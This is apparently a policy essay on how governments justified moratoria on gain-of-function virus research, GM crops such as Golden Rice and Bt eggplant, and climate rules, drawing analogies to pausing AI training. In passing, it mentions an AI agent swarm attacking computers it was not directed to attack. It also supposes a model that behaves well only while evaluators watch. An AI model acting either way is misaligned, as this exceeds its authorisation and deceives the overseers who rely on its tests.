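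When the two teams tried to publish in 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked for a delay. It feared that somebody could use the details to build a weapon, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. In early 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which lasted more than eight months. The halt depended on the restraint of every laboratory involved, the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. Both papers came out later that year.

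The government stepped in two years later. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that its staff had moved anthrax bacteria and a deadly flu strain out of secure laboratories, believing the samples were harmless. On October 17 of that year, the White House announced a pause on funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked the biosecurity board to manage a review. The pause ended on December 19, 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, would put proposals to make viruses more dangerous through an extra stage of review.

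### Two estimates from the same accident records

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a center for health security, estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. They used accident reports that laboratories had sent to the CDC between 2004 and 2010. The reports recorded four infections among workers in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Earlier studies suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for every year that one laboratory does the work.

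They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so they expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Both ends of that range use the 0.1% probability, and using the 0.01% probability would lower the bottom end to 200.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) started from the same records and concluded that his own laboratory, to which ten people had access, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how the two calculations differ, using the upper end of each side's range.

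| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.014%, counting per worker and noting that no reported infection involved a virus | 14-fold |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | No reduction | 90% reduction | 10-fold |
| Vaccinating the staff | No reduction | 65% reduction | 3-fold |
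| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No reduction | 80% reduction | 5-fold |
| Chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak, before safeguards | 60% | 60% | None |
| Less virus given off by a vaccinated, treated worker | No reduction | 99% reduction | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | No reduction | 99% reduction | 100-fold |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | No reduction | 50% reduction | 2-fold |
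| Chance of an outbreak per laboratory-year | 0.12% | 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |

Most of the gap comes from the two 99% reductions. Together they lower the risk 10,000-fold, while all of Fouchier's other adjustments lower it 4,000-fold. Without these two reductions, his 33 billion years would fall to about 3.3 million. He based the quarantine figure on a worker confined at home, who would meet at most one other person, compared with about 100 over five ordinary days. He cited studies of vaccines and antiviral drugs to support the reduction in virus, but called it an assumption.

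Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, thought that vaccination and drugs would probably make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They added that quarantine helps only if somebody notices the infection, and that in most laboratory infections nobody could identify a direct cause. The point about detection is very strong, because if one infected worker in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can cut the risk at most tenfold, however strict it is. That worker would also get no antiviral drugs, so a single oversight removes several safeguards at once, yet Fouchier multiplied the safeguards together as if they failed independently. None of them would have helped with the CDC's accidents, because the germs had already left the laboratory that was prepared for them.

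Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to the 14-fold difference on statistical grounds. Finding no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is tiny. If the true rate were 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Russia and elsewhere, and laboratories often fail to report infections.

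Their own estimate had weaknesses. It ignored Fouchier's extra precautions, although they conceded that he deserved some credit for them. They reached their highest death toll by assuming that a laboratory strain would keep the 60% death rate recorded for wild H5N1 and spread like an ordinary pandemic flu. Fouchier thought that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, and that the 60% figure was too high because doctors miss mild cases.

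That argument weakened his case for doing the experiments. They were meant to show which wild viruses might become dangerous to people, and they cannot do that if ferrets are a poor guide. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that a quarter of the strains that spread among ferrets would be dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still enormous, but health officials who relied on the experiments would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four.

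On Fouchier's probability, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year, compared with 1.4 million on the other side's highest figure. Almost any drawback of a pause would outweigh its benefit on his estimate, and hardly any would on theirs. But the two sides disagreed less deeply than forecasters of AI risk do, because they used the same records and method and could name the numbers they disputed. A good study could have settled much of the dispute, and both sides said they were willing to let independent assessors judge the disputed safeguards.

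### The studies the government paid for

NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident with this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. It thought the risk from deliberate misuse was about as serious, and it expected a laboratory outbreak of ordinary influenza strains to kill 4 million to 80 million people.

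Gryphon's range covers the whole country, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01% to 0.1% is for a single laboratory, so the study suggested that they had been too pessimistic. It suggested that Fouchier's figure was much further off. Even Gryphon's lowest estimate, one pandemic in 50,000 years, is more than 600,000 times his figure for a single laboratory, and no country has anywhere near that many laboratories doing such work.

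However, the study could not supply the numbers that the two sides had argued about. Fouchier had written that nobody knew exactly how well each safety measure worked, and he hoped the government's assessment would find out. Two members of the Gryphon team later wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) that researchers still had to do the basic work on why laboratory accidents happen, which three years of paused experiments had not produced. By Randall's standard, which favors remedies that generate evidence, the government should have spent some of that time measuring how often trained people make mistakes in high-containment laboratories.

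NIH also commissioned an ethics report from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, who published it in 2016 as *Gain-of-Function Research*. Selgelid placed experiments on a spectrum instead of drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. He used eight considerations, including whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks, how far the researchers have reduced the risks, how good the evidence is, whether the burdens fall fairly, and whether the public has had a say. This treats uncertainty sensibly, since an experiment can do badly on one consideration and make up for it on others. But an official has to either fund a study or refuse it, and two officials who agreed about where it lay on the spectrum could still disagree about whether to fund it.

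The reviewers who approved such experiments after 2017 had more definite principles. One required that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well. Evans (2018) objected in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that a different experiment can serve the same purpose while answering a different question. If the purpose is to protect people from flu, a study that improves vaccines might do as much good without creating a new virus.

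Nobody seems to have polled scientists before and after the Gryphon study, so there is no direct measure of whether it changed minds. The best-known scientists on each side kept their positions. In January 2015 Lipsitch had called such research "exceptionally risky" and wanted the government to stop it for good, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*. He was still arguing for tighter rules in 2026. Casadevall and his colleagues were still defending the experiments in 2023, arguing that they can establish causes more convincingly than observation can. The study had more effect on policy. The biosecurity board drew on it in 2016 when it advised that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments needed extra review, and the government then replaced the general pause with case-by-case decisions.

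### What the 2014 pause demanded of dissenters

The pause applied only to US government funding. No American law prohibited Fouchier from continuing, and he also had funding from the European Union. The US government could influence work at his Rotterdam laboratory only because NIH had helped to pay for it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces both of the disputed ferret studies to a single NIH grant.

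A condition on a grant is less coercive than a ban, if it is coercive at all. The state does not owe any particular scientist a grant, and it turns down most applicants for reasons they think mistaken. The nurse who fears AI might also fear these experiments, and she could object to her taxes paying for them. A government that stops funding the work therefore needs a weaker justification than one that closes a laboratory. It has to show that it chose reasonably among the uses of public money, which it can do without claiming that the scientist's estimate is wrong.

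The condition can still do laboratories serious harm. Few private donors pay for work on dangerous viruses, and a laboratory that loses a grant may have to dismiss people it spent years training. The caution also spread to related work. A Wisconsin team developing better strains for flu vaccines stated in Ping et al. (2015), *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses*, that it had completed all its experiments before the pause began.

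Three features made the pause easier on the researchers. It allowed exemptions for work that an agency head considered urgently necessary for public health or national security, and NIH, which stopped 21 projects at first, later let ten of them continue. It was temporary. The government also paid for an assessment in which the researchers could challenge the risk estimate, a chance Judge Lee wanted the Los Angeles school employees to have. The founders of the AI company could reasonably ask for the same. The time limit was the weakest of the three features, because the pause would end only when the review did, and the review took more than three years.

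These concessions gave the other side of the dispute reason to complain. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, a laboratory was exposing the whole world to a serious risk, and the source of its money made no difference to the victims. The argument from risk imposition therefore supports stopping the experiment whether NIH or a foundation pays for it. A rule that leaves private and foreign laboratories alone may also remove little of the risk, since the work can move to them. Giordano and DiEuliis, who work on military and security questions, warn in *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (2025) that American limits may even help rival countries and terrorists get ahead. In Europe, where Fouchier worked, Fears and ter Meulen reported in *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* (2015) that a working group of the science academies had emphasized safeguards.

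Because the pause was limited, it was easy to defend to Fouchier but hard to defend to anyone who accepted Lipsitch's estimate. It was a reasonable compromise for a government that did not know which of them was right. It imposed a modest burden, left dissenters free to work elsewhere, and produced some information, though less than it should have.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that sorted federally funded work into two categories and allowed both under supervision. NIH described the categories as research whose results people could misuse and research on germs with enhanced pandemic potential. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." It also told officials to revise or replace the policy within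 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

The 2025 halt was harsher than the 2014 one. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out the agency's first steps two days after the order. In June NIH announced that it would end its support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, suspend it everywhere else, and accept no requests for exceptions. It halted 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on why the American rules are controversial. Many of the halted projects seem unlikely to start a pandemic, but their leaders could not request an exception on that ground.

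The U.S. government issued the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026. It bars federal money for research with any biological agent if the research is likely enough to have one of seven results, such as making the agent spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one, and that result could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such a result needs a recommendation from a new independent board, which is supposed to answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security reasons.

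The policy does not give a probability. An outcome counts as possible if relevant experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it highly unlikely. Fouchier and Lipsitch are both relevant experts, and they would give opposite answers. The policy also relies on scientists to assess their own proposals first. A scientist who sincerely believed Fouchier's calculation could sign a statement that his work posed no such danger, and the statement would stand unless his university, the funding agency or an auditor disagreed. The earlier federal boards, which included a bioethicist, had assessed the social consequences themselves. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) draw on their experience of those boards to propose several layers of review, so that the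 judgment does not depend on the first person to make it.

The new penalties are also much heavier than the loss of one grant. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and, for up to five years, its right to apply for more life-science money. Institutions that accept federal money must also check their privately funded research for the same dangers and report the findings to the government every year. A university that accepts federal money for cancer research therefore takes on duties concerning flu experiments that a foundation pays for. In a free-speech case in 2013, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between conditions that define what a program pays for and conditions that reach outside it. The 2014 pause was of the first, milder kind. The 2026 policy goes some way toward the second, and the further it goes, the more justification the government owes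 to the people it binds.

Both opponents and supporters of tighter rules have criticized the policy. The American Society for Microbiology says that shutting down such broad categories of research will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy would frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. Lipsitch thinks the vague wording makes the policy so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted the same worry about wording among other supporters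 of tighter rules.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects halted in 2025 on hold until NIH set its own requirements, which were due by November 17. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, listed no such requirements and showed the projects still on hold, a year and a half after the order that stopped them. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

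The government declares in the new policy that research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should not take place "in any circumstance", in the United States or abroad. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute from Congress. Until Congress passes one, a company that takes no federal money may still, subject to older safety laws, perform experiments for which a university would lose its grants.

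## Moratoria on genetically modified crops

Scientists disagreed about the gain-of-function experiments, so the US government couldn't simply follow the experts. On genetically modified crops, most expert bodies, including national academies, agreed with the farmers and seed companies who denied that the crops were unusually dangerous. Much of the public, especially in Europe, feared the crops, so governments often couldn't follow both the scientists and the voters.

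A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Most GM crops on the market either survive a weedkiller that kills the plants around them or make a protein, taken from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that poisons certain insects. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996.

### What experts and the public thought

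In Eurobarometer surveys from 2010, 66% of people in the European Union said GM food worried them, and 59% disagreed that it was safe for their family's health. Kappel uses these surveys to illustrate a fact-dependent disagreement. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 37% of US adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of the country's largest scientific society. In Pew's 2019 and 2020 survey of 20 countries and territories, a median of 48% called GM food unsafe and 13% called it safe.

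In 2010 the European Commission summarized 130 research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than other crops.

Kappel's claim that no regulator or study has documented any significant risk is too strong. According to the National Academies, weeds that have evolved resistance to weedkillers are a major agricultural problem. A few laboratories have also reported harm to animals, although in 2013 a journal retracted the best-known of these studies, which was on rats. That year a network of more than 90 scientists declared that there was no consensus on safety. They were a small minority but, unlike people who deny that lead is dangerous, they were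 not cranks.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the people most opposed to GM food scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge and rated their own understanding highest. But Europeans had reason to distrust official reassurance. During the epidemic of mad cow disease, British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that the disease had probably infected people. The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn.

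### The European halt and the World Trade Organization

The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, though it never passed a moratorium. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop needed approval for the whole union, and national governments could hold that up. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain, and the European Commission stopped pushing applications through. The labeling rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the Commission approved a type of GM sweet corn for sale as food.

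The EU was at least able to meet the condition for ending this halt. A pause on AI that lasted until experts agreed would have no such condition. Little changed for farmers in 2004, though. An American seed company had applied in 2001 to sell a Bt maize called 1507 for planting. When governments voted on it in 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed it, too few under the EU's weighted voting to reject it. Under EU law, the Commission was then expected to approve the maize, but it never did.

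The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew most of the world's GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's delays in approving such crops. A WTO treaty lets governments protect health as strictly as they like if they base their measures on a scientific risk assessment and do not delay approvals unduly. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had run a de facto moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of 27 applications. The EU had argued that the science was still developing. The panel answered that a government facing uncertainty still had to decide whether to approve a crop, reject it or attach conditions.

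The panel also ruled against nine bans that six governments had placed on crops the EU had already approved. The best defense of the bans was Article 5.7 of the treaty, which allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as the government seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. But the EU's own scientific committees had assessed each crop, looked at the governments' reasons for the bans and found nothing to change their conclusions. The panel held that because there had been enough evidence for a risk assessment, the evidence was not "insufficient" and the exception did not apply.

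That standard is harsh on a government that accepts the assessment but thinks it leaves too much doubt. The WTO's appeal judges were more lenient in 2008, in a dispute over beef from cattle treated with hormones. They said that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient, and that a government may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. A government that relied on the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could easily meet that condition.

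The 2006 panel faulted the EU for delaying decisions and the six governments for contradicting assessments they could not answer scientifically, so a government that assessed a crop properly and then rejected it might still have won. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, whether the EU may require approval before sale, or whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law.

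### Risks that are more than hypothetical

European judges had already considered how much evidence is needed to justify a precautionary measure. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because this use might make bacteria resistant to related drugs that hospitals needed. The EU's scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate danger. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued.

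In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that officials may act before a risk is proven, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The data available at the time must adequately support the risk, even if they are not conclusive. Pfizer lost because officials had studies suggesting that antibiotic resistance could spread from animals to people. Officials could reject the scientific committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges added that a scientific committee has no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, so its authority alone cannot justify the use of public power.

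The Pfizer test rules out a ban based on a frightening story, but it does not require the proof that the founders demand. It sets no probability threshold, so a judge has to decide when the support is adequate. A government that wanted to limit AI agents could cite the swarm that attacked computers it had not been directed to attack. To defend a rule meant to prevent human extinction, the government would have to extrapolate from such incidents to a far larger event, and a judge might well call the last steps conjecture.

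The EU approved MON 810, a Bt maize, in 1998. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission for emergency measures against it, citing new Italian research, and banned it by decree that July. In September the EU's food safety agency reported that the research contained nothing new that would justify emergency measures. The Italian farmer Giorgio Fidenato and others planted the maize in 2014, and the authorities prosecuted them, according to the news site EUbusiness. The Italian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the precautionary principle was enough to support such a ban.

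The European Court of Justice ruled in September 2017 that a government may ban an EU-approved GM crop as an emergency measure only if it is evident that the crop is likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. Uncertainty can justify provisional limits on food in general, but an approved GM crop has already been through a full scientific assessment.

An AI developer whose model had passed official tests could ask for the same treatment, with the burden of proof returning to the government after approval. That would be fair if the tests were good. But if a model can learn to behave well only while evaluators are watching, passing the tests is weaker evidence of safety than years of feeding trials are for maize, and a regulator would need more freedom to change her mind.

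### Opting out without giving a reason

By 2017 Italy no longer had to claim an emergency to ban the growing of a genetically modified crop. Under a directive that the EU adopted in 2015, a government may ask, without giving a reason, for its territory to be left out of a crop's authorization. If the company that holds the authorization does not object within 30 days, the exclusion takes effect. If it does object, the government may still ban cultivation, but only on compelling grounds, such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, that do not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. "Public policy", the ground nearest to general public unease, is not enough by itself. Seventeen countries and parts of two others opted out of MON 810 in 2015, and Monsanto, its maker, did not object.

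Fidenato kept planting the maize. The authorities ordered him to destroy the plants and fined him €50,000 (Blenkinsop, Reuters, 2026). He argued that the opt-out broke EU rules on proportionality, discrimination, free trade and the freedom to run a business. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of these arguments (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms*, 2026). The judges gave legislators broad discretion over a subject with complex political, economic and social effects. They also noted that Italians could still import and buy products containing the maize.

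The weak part of the judgment is its use of consent. The Court held that a government has to justify a ban only if the holder of the authorization objects, and that Monsanto's silence ruled out any interference with the freedom to conduct a business. But Fidenato was not silent, and he lost his crop and paid the fine, while Monsanto could easily give up a small market. This is like letting a government ban a kind of AI model because its largest maker had not objected, without owing any explanation to a small firm that relied on it. The duty Bellolio describes, to justify the factual basis of laws, would be empty if governments could escape it this way.

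Europe's rules for newer techniques took just as long to catch up with the science. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the Court of Justice decided that the existing GMO law covered edited plants, and the EU did not replace that arrangement until June 17, 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories: plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, which are exempt from most of the GMO rules, and plants with larger changes, which remain under those rules and which governments may still ban from cultivation. The European Commission says that science had outpaced the old rules and that the new ones will apply from July 17, 2028.

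Some of the remaining limits have little to do with how breeders made the plant. An edited plant that tolerates a weedkiller or makes a known insecticide falls into the stricter category, however small the change. Organic farmers may use neither category. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list these exclusions and the lack of a similar path for edited animals among the reform's limitations. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), by contrast, opponents accuse the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The law requires labels on bags of edited seed so that farmers can choose, but it guarantees shoppers labels only for the stricter category.

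### Eggplant and Golden Rice in the Philippines

In 2010 the Philippine government allowed the University of the Philippines to run field trials of a Bt eggplant that resists a common caterpillar. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court in April 2012, arguing that the eggplant's safety was uncertain and that officials had not consulted the public properly. The researchers replied that nobody would eat the eggplants, that workers would chop, boil and bury the leftovers, and that the trials were meant to find out whether the plant did any harm.

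In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court permanently stopped the trials and suspended new applications for any GM organism until the government wrote better rules. It held that the case for precaution is strongest when a harm is uncertain, possibly irreversible and possibly serious, and it found that all three conditions were met. It quoted the 90 scientists who denied that there was a consensus and pointed to India, where the government had suspended Bt eggplant in 2010. It also said that accepting uncertainty is an ethical matter on which farmers and the public should be heard as well as scientists. A concurring opinion reasoned that the researchers could not call the trials harmless while admitting that they were running them to check for harm. That reasoning would rule out all experiments, since researchers run them to learn what they do not yet know.

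Rupert Read and David Burnham, in *Risky Business*, reserve the precautionary principle for risks that could spread through a whole system and ruin it beyond recovery. They include GM crops because vast uniform plantings might collapse. If people keep running a risk of ruin, they argue, ruin becomes a statistical certainty. That holds only if the risk stays about the same. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2%. Conventional crops can be uniform too. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most conventional hybrids shared the same weakness.

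The Supreme Court withdrew its decision in July 2016. Writing for the court, Justice Estela Perlas-Bernabe found that the trials had ended and the permits had expired before the lower court ruled, leaving nothing to stop. She called any future threat from the trials "more imagined than real" and warned that a ruling on safety would hold up research. Because the court reversed itself on a procedural ground, it never addressed the researchers' complaint that the judges had relied on studies that nobody had offered in evidence and that concerned maize, not eggplant.

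The dispute then returned over Golden Rice, which makes beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill small children. The government registered the rice and cleared the eggplant for planting in 2022, and the campaigners sued again. On April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked both permits for lack of "full scientific certainty", Jane Bautista reported in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*. The order at first also covered other GM crops, but in August the judges dropped that part to avoid being accused of violating due process, according to the Inquirer. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local rice, appealed to the Supreme Court.

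The Philippine courts' rules tell judges to apply the precautionary principle whenever full scientific certainty about a causal link is missing. Read and Burnham, who support banning GM crops, think this wording demands so much certainty that the principle always seems to apply. They are right, and the result is odd. Filipino farmers grew GM maize on 741,000 hectares in 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), while the rice designed for malnourished children stayed off the market. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the order.

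Judges in such cases need someone to teach them the science. In the eggplant case, the Court of Appeals questioned both sides' experts together, which one Supreme Court justice thought had only confused matters. ISAAA, a pro-biotechnology group that had been a party to that case, and the seed company Bayer held a workshop for judges and officials in September 2025. ISAAA then took members of the judiciary to a seed plant in autumn 2026, according to its report *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). The science it taught may well be sound, but campaigners who lose the next case will have a fair complaint about who taught it. An AI court that learned about model safety from developers would invite the same complaint.

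### What the delay cost

The best-known estimate concerns Golden Rice in India. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that the delay in approving it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years over a decade. They started from earlier estimates of how much death and disability the rice could prevent, assumed that India could have begun growing it in 2002, and added up the missed benefits. They also calculated that the delay was rational only if the Indian authorities thought approval would bring costs of at least $199 million a year.

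The estimate of 1.4 million starts counting too early. The first Golden Rice contained very little beta-carotene, and scientists announced a version with up to 23 times as much only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeding problems had delayed the rice more than protesters had, since an early line yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine trials. The 1.4 million is therefore an upper estimate of the losses caused by opposition up to 2014. These objections do not justify the Court of Appeals' decision in 2024, which stopped a finished variety.

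In a 2017 study, Wesseler and others estimated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting Bt maize in 2006. The range is wide because the link between harvests and deaths is poorly understood. Estimates of farmers' losses rest on firmer data. Several Australian states banned GM canola in 2004 to protect export markets, although the national regulator had found it safe. Scott Biden, Stuart Smyth and Darren Hudson estimated that by 2014 Australian farmers had lost A$486 million compared with adopting the crop at the Canadian pace.

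The best evidence on genetically modified eggplant comes from Bangladesh, which approved it in 2013. In a randomized trial that Akhter Ahmed and colleagues published in 2021, farmers who grew it harvested about 51% more per hectare and spent over a third less on pesticides. Philippine trials could have produced similar evidence years earlier. In India, a minister suspended the crop in 2010 until the public and scientists were satisfied, and the suspension was still in place in 2025. Such halts can outlast the doubts behind them because a minister gains little by lifting one and gets the blame if anything goes wrong, while few farmers will campaign for a seed they have never been allowed to grow.

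### Refusing a technology for other reasons

Many opponents object to GM crops for reasons that safety studies cannot address. Around 1999, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues held discussion groups about the crops in five European countries. Participants asked why anyone needed the crops, who would profit and who had decided to develop them, but seldom demanded zero risk. The Philippine petitioners wanted farmers to lead a different kind of agriculture, as GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped* shows. European legislators worried about patents on seeds.

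A democracy may restrict GM crops for reasons other than safety. Towns limit the height of buildings without showing that tall ones are dangerous, and a legislature that wants small farms may protect them. Looser GM rules would also impose on some people. Under the new EU law, for instance, an organic farmer does not lose her certification because of stray gene-edited plants. Pollen drifts, so legislators need some rule of this kind, and any rule they choose will bind somebody who dislikes it. On this view, Fidenato lost an ordinary vote about how Italians should farm, and he has as much reason to respect it as a builder has to respect a height limit.

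A ban can be defended as protecting a style of farming only if the government gives that as its reason. Italy told the Commission in 2013 that MON 810 was dangerous. If its real aim was to protect a style of farming, then Fidenato, who was prosecuted for planting the crop, spent years answering an argument that nobody was relying on, and voters could not judge whether that aim was worth a ban. The 2015 directive improves on this by separating such reasons from claims about risk, but it also lets governments ban a crop without giving a reason.

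Public fear alone is a much weaker ground for a moratorium than a preference for small farms, because a fear based on a factual mistake gives no reason for a rule once someone corrects the mistake, while the preference remains. Those who defend fear as a ground can argue that anxiety is itself a harm, and that voters need not defer to experts who misjudged mad cow disease. But if fear were enough, a majority that wrongly believed a vaccine was poisonous could ban it for everyone. A frightened public is still entitled to labels, honest answers and a share in the decision, none of which requires banning the seed for farmers who don't share the fear.

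Voters who dislike what AI does to work or schools could likewise restrict it without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Those objections would support limits on how companies use AI, but they would hardly justify stopping the founders' training run, because it affects nobody's job until they release the model.

The legitimacy of a ban also depends on who bears the burden. Four Philippine provinces and islands, including Bohol and Benguet, have local bans on growing GM crops. The people who voted for those bans bear most of the burden themselves, and a farmer who objects can campaign against the ban. The order against Golden Rice covers the whole country, and the people with the most to gain from the rice are children under five, who cannot vote.

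## Climate policy and those who dispute the science

Scientists overwhelmingly agree that climate change is dangerous, whereas most saw no unusual danger in GM crops, though much of the public did. Those who reject the finding on climate include some of the companies that governments want to restrict. When Mark Lynas and colleagues checked a random sample of 3,000 climate papers in 2021, they found only four that doubted that humans were warming the planet. Governments have relied on this science to limit emissions from cars and power plants, whether or not the manufacturers and owners accepted it.

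### Cause, damage and the discount rate

Opponents of climate rules reject different parts of the risk estimate. Some deny that humans cause most of the warming. Others accept the cause but expect modest damage, because they think people will build sea walls and plant different crops. This second view is harder to refute, because nobody has observed an economy in a world three degrees warmer and economists have to extrapolate from hot summers and bad harvests.

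Still others accept that human activity is warming the climate and that the warming will do damage, but don't want to pay much now to prevent losses in a hundred years. Economists express this as a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future losses to compare them with present costs. Nicholas Stern used about 1.4% in his 2006 review for the British government, while William Nordhaus used rates that averaged about 4% over a century. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate ($1 trillion divided by 1.014¹⁰⁰) and about $20 billion at Nordhaus's. Although the two don't disagree about the temperature record, Stern would therefore spend about 12 times as much to prevent the same damage.

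Choices about whose harm to count and how steeply to discount the future have large effects on regulation. The Obama administration put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $50. President Trump's first administration cut the figure to between $1 and $7, mainly by leaving out harm to other countries and using a higher discount rate.

Someone who denies that humans are warming the planet has to explain away a large body of measurements. Nordhaus accepted those measurements. His case for a higher discount rate rested partly on a factual claim about what people could earn by investing the money elsewhere and partly on a view about how much they owe to descendants who will probably be richer. Voters are entitled to settle what they owe their descendants, as they settle other questions of fairness. A government that called Nordhaus's supporters deniers would be presenting its own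 opinion about justice between generations as a finding of physics.

### Precaution before certainty

Governments wrote precaution into climate law before scientists had established that people were causing the warming. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, reported that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century. The IPCC's *Working Group I* later recalled that this broadly fitted the climate models, but that the panel could not yet attribute the warming to greenhouse gases.

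In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 3.3 (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*) applied to the climate much the same rule as that year's Rio Declaration, that uncertainty about a serious threat was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The IPCC's *Working Group III* takes the precautionary principle in the UN climate convention to mean that governments should act before they have full information. That is a fair reading, but a doubter can still reply that somebody has to show that a threat exists, and that any government can argue that a particular measure costs too much. The convention also asked little at first, which made acting on an unproven threat much easier to justify. Countries had to report their emissions, and rich ones were to aim to return to their 1990 levels, with no penalty for missing the aim.

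The IPCC became more certain with each assessment:

| Assessment | What the IPCC concluded about human influence on the warming |
|---|---|
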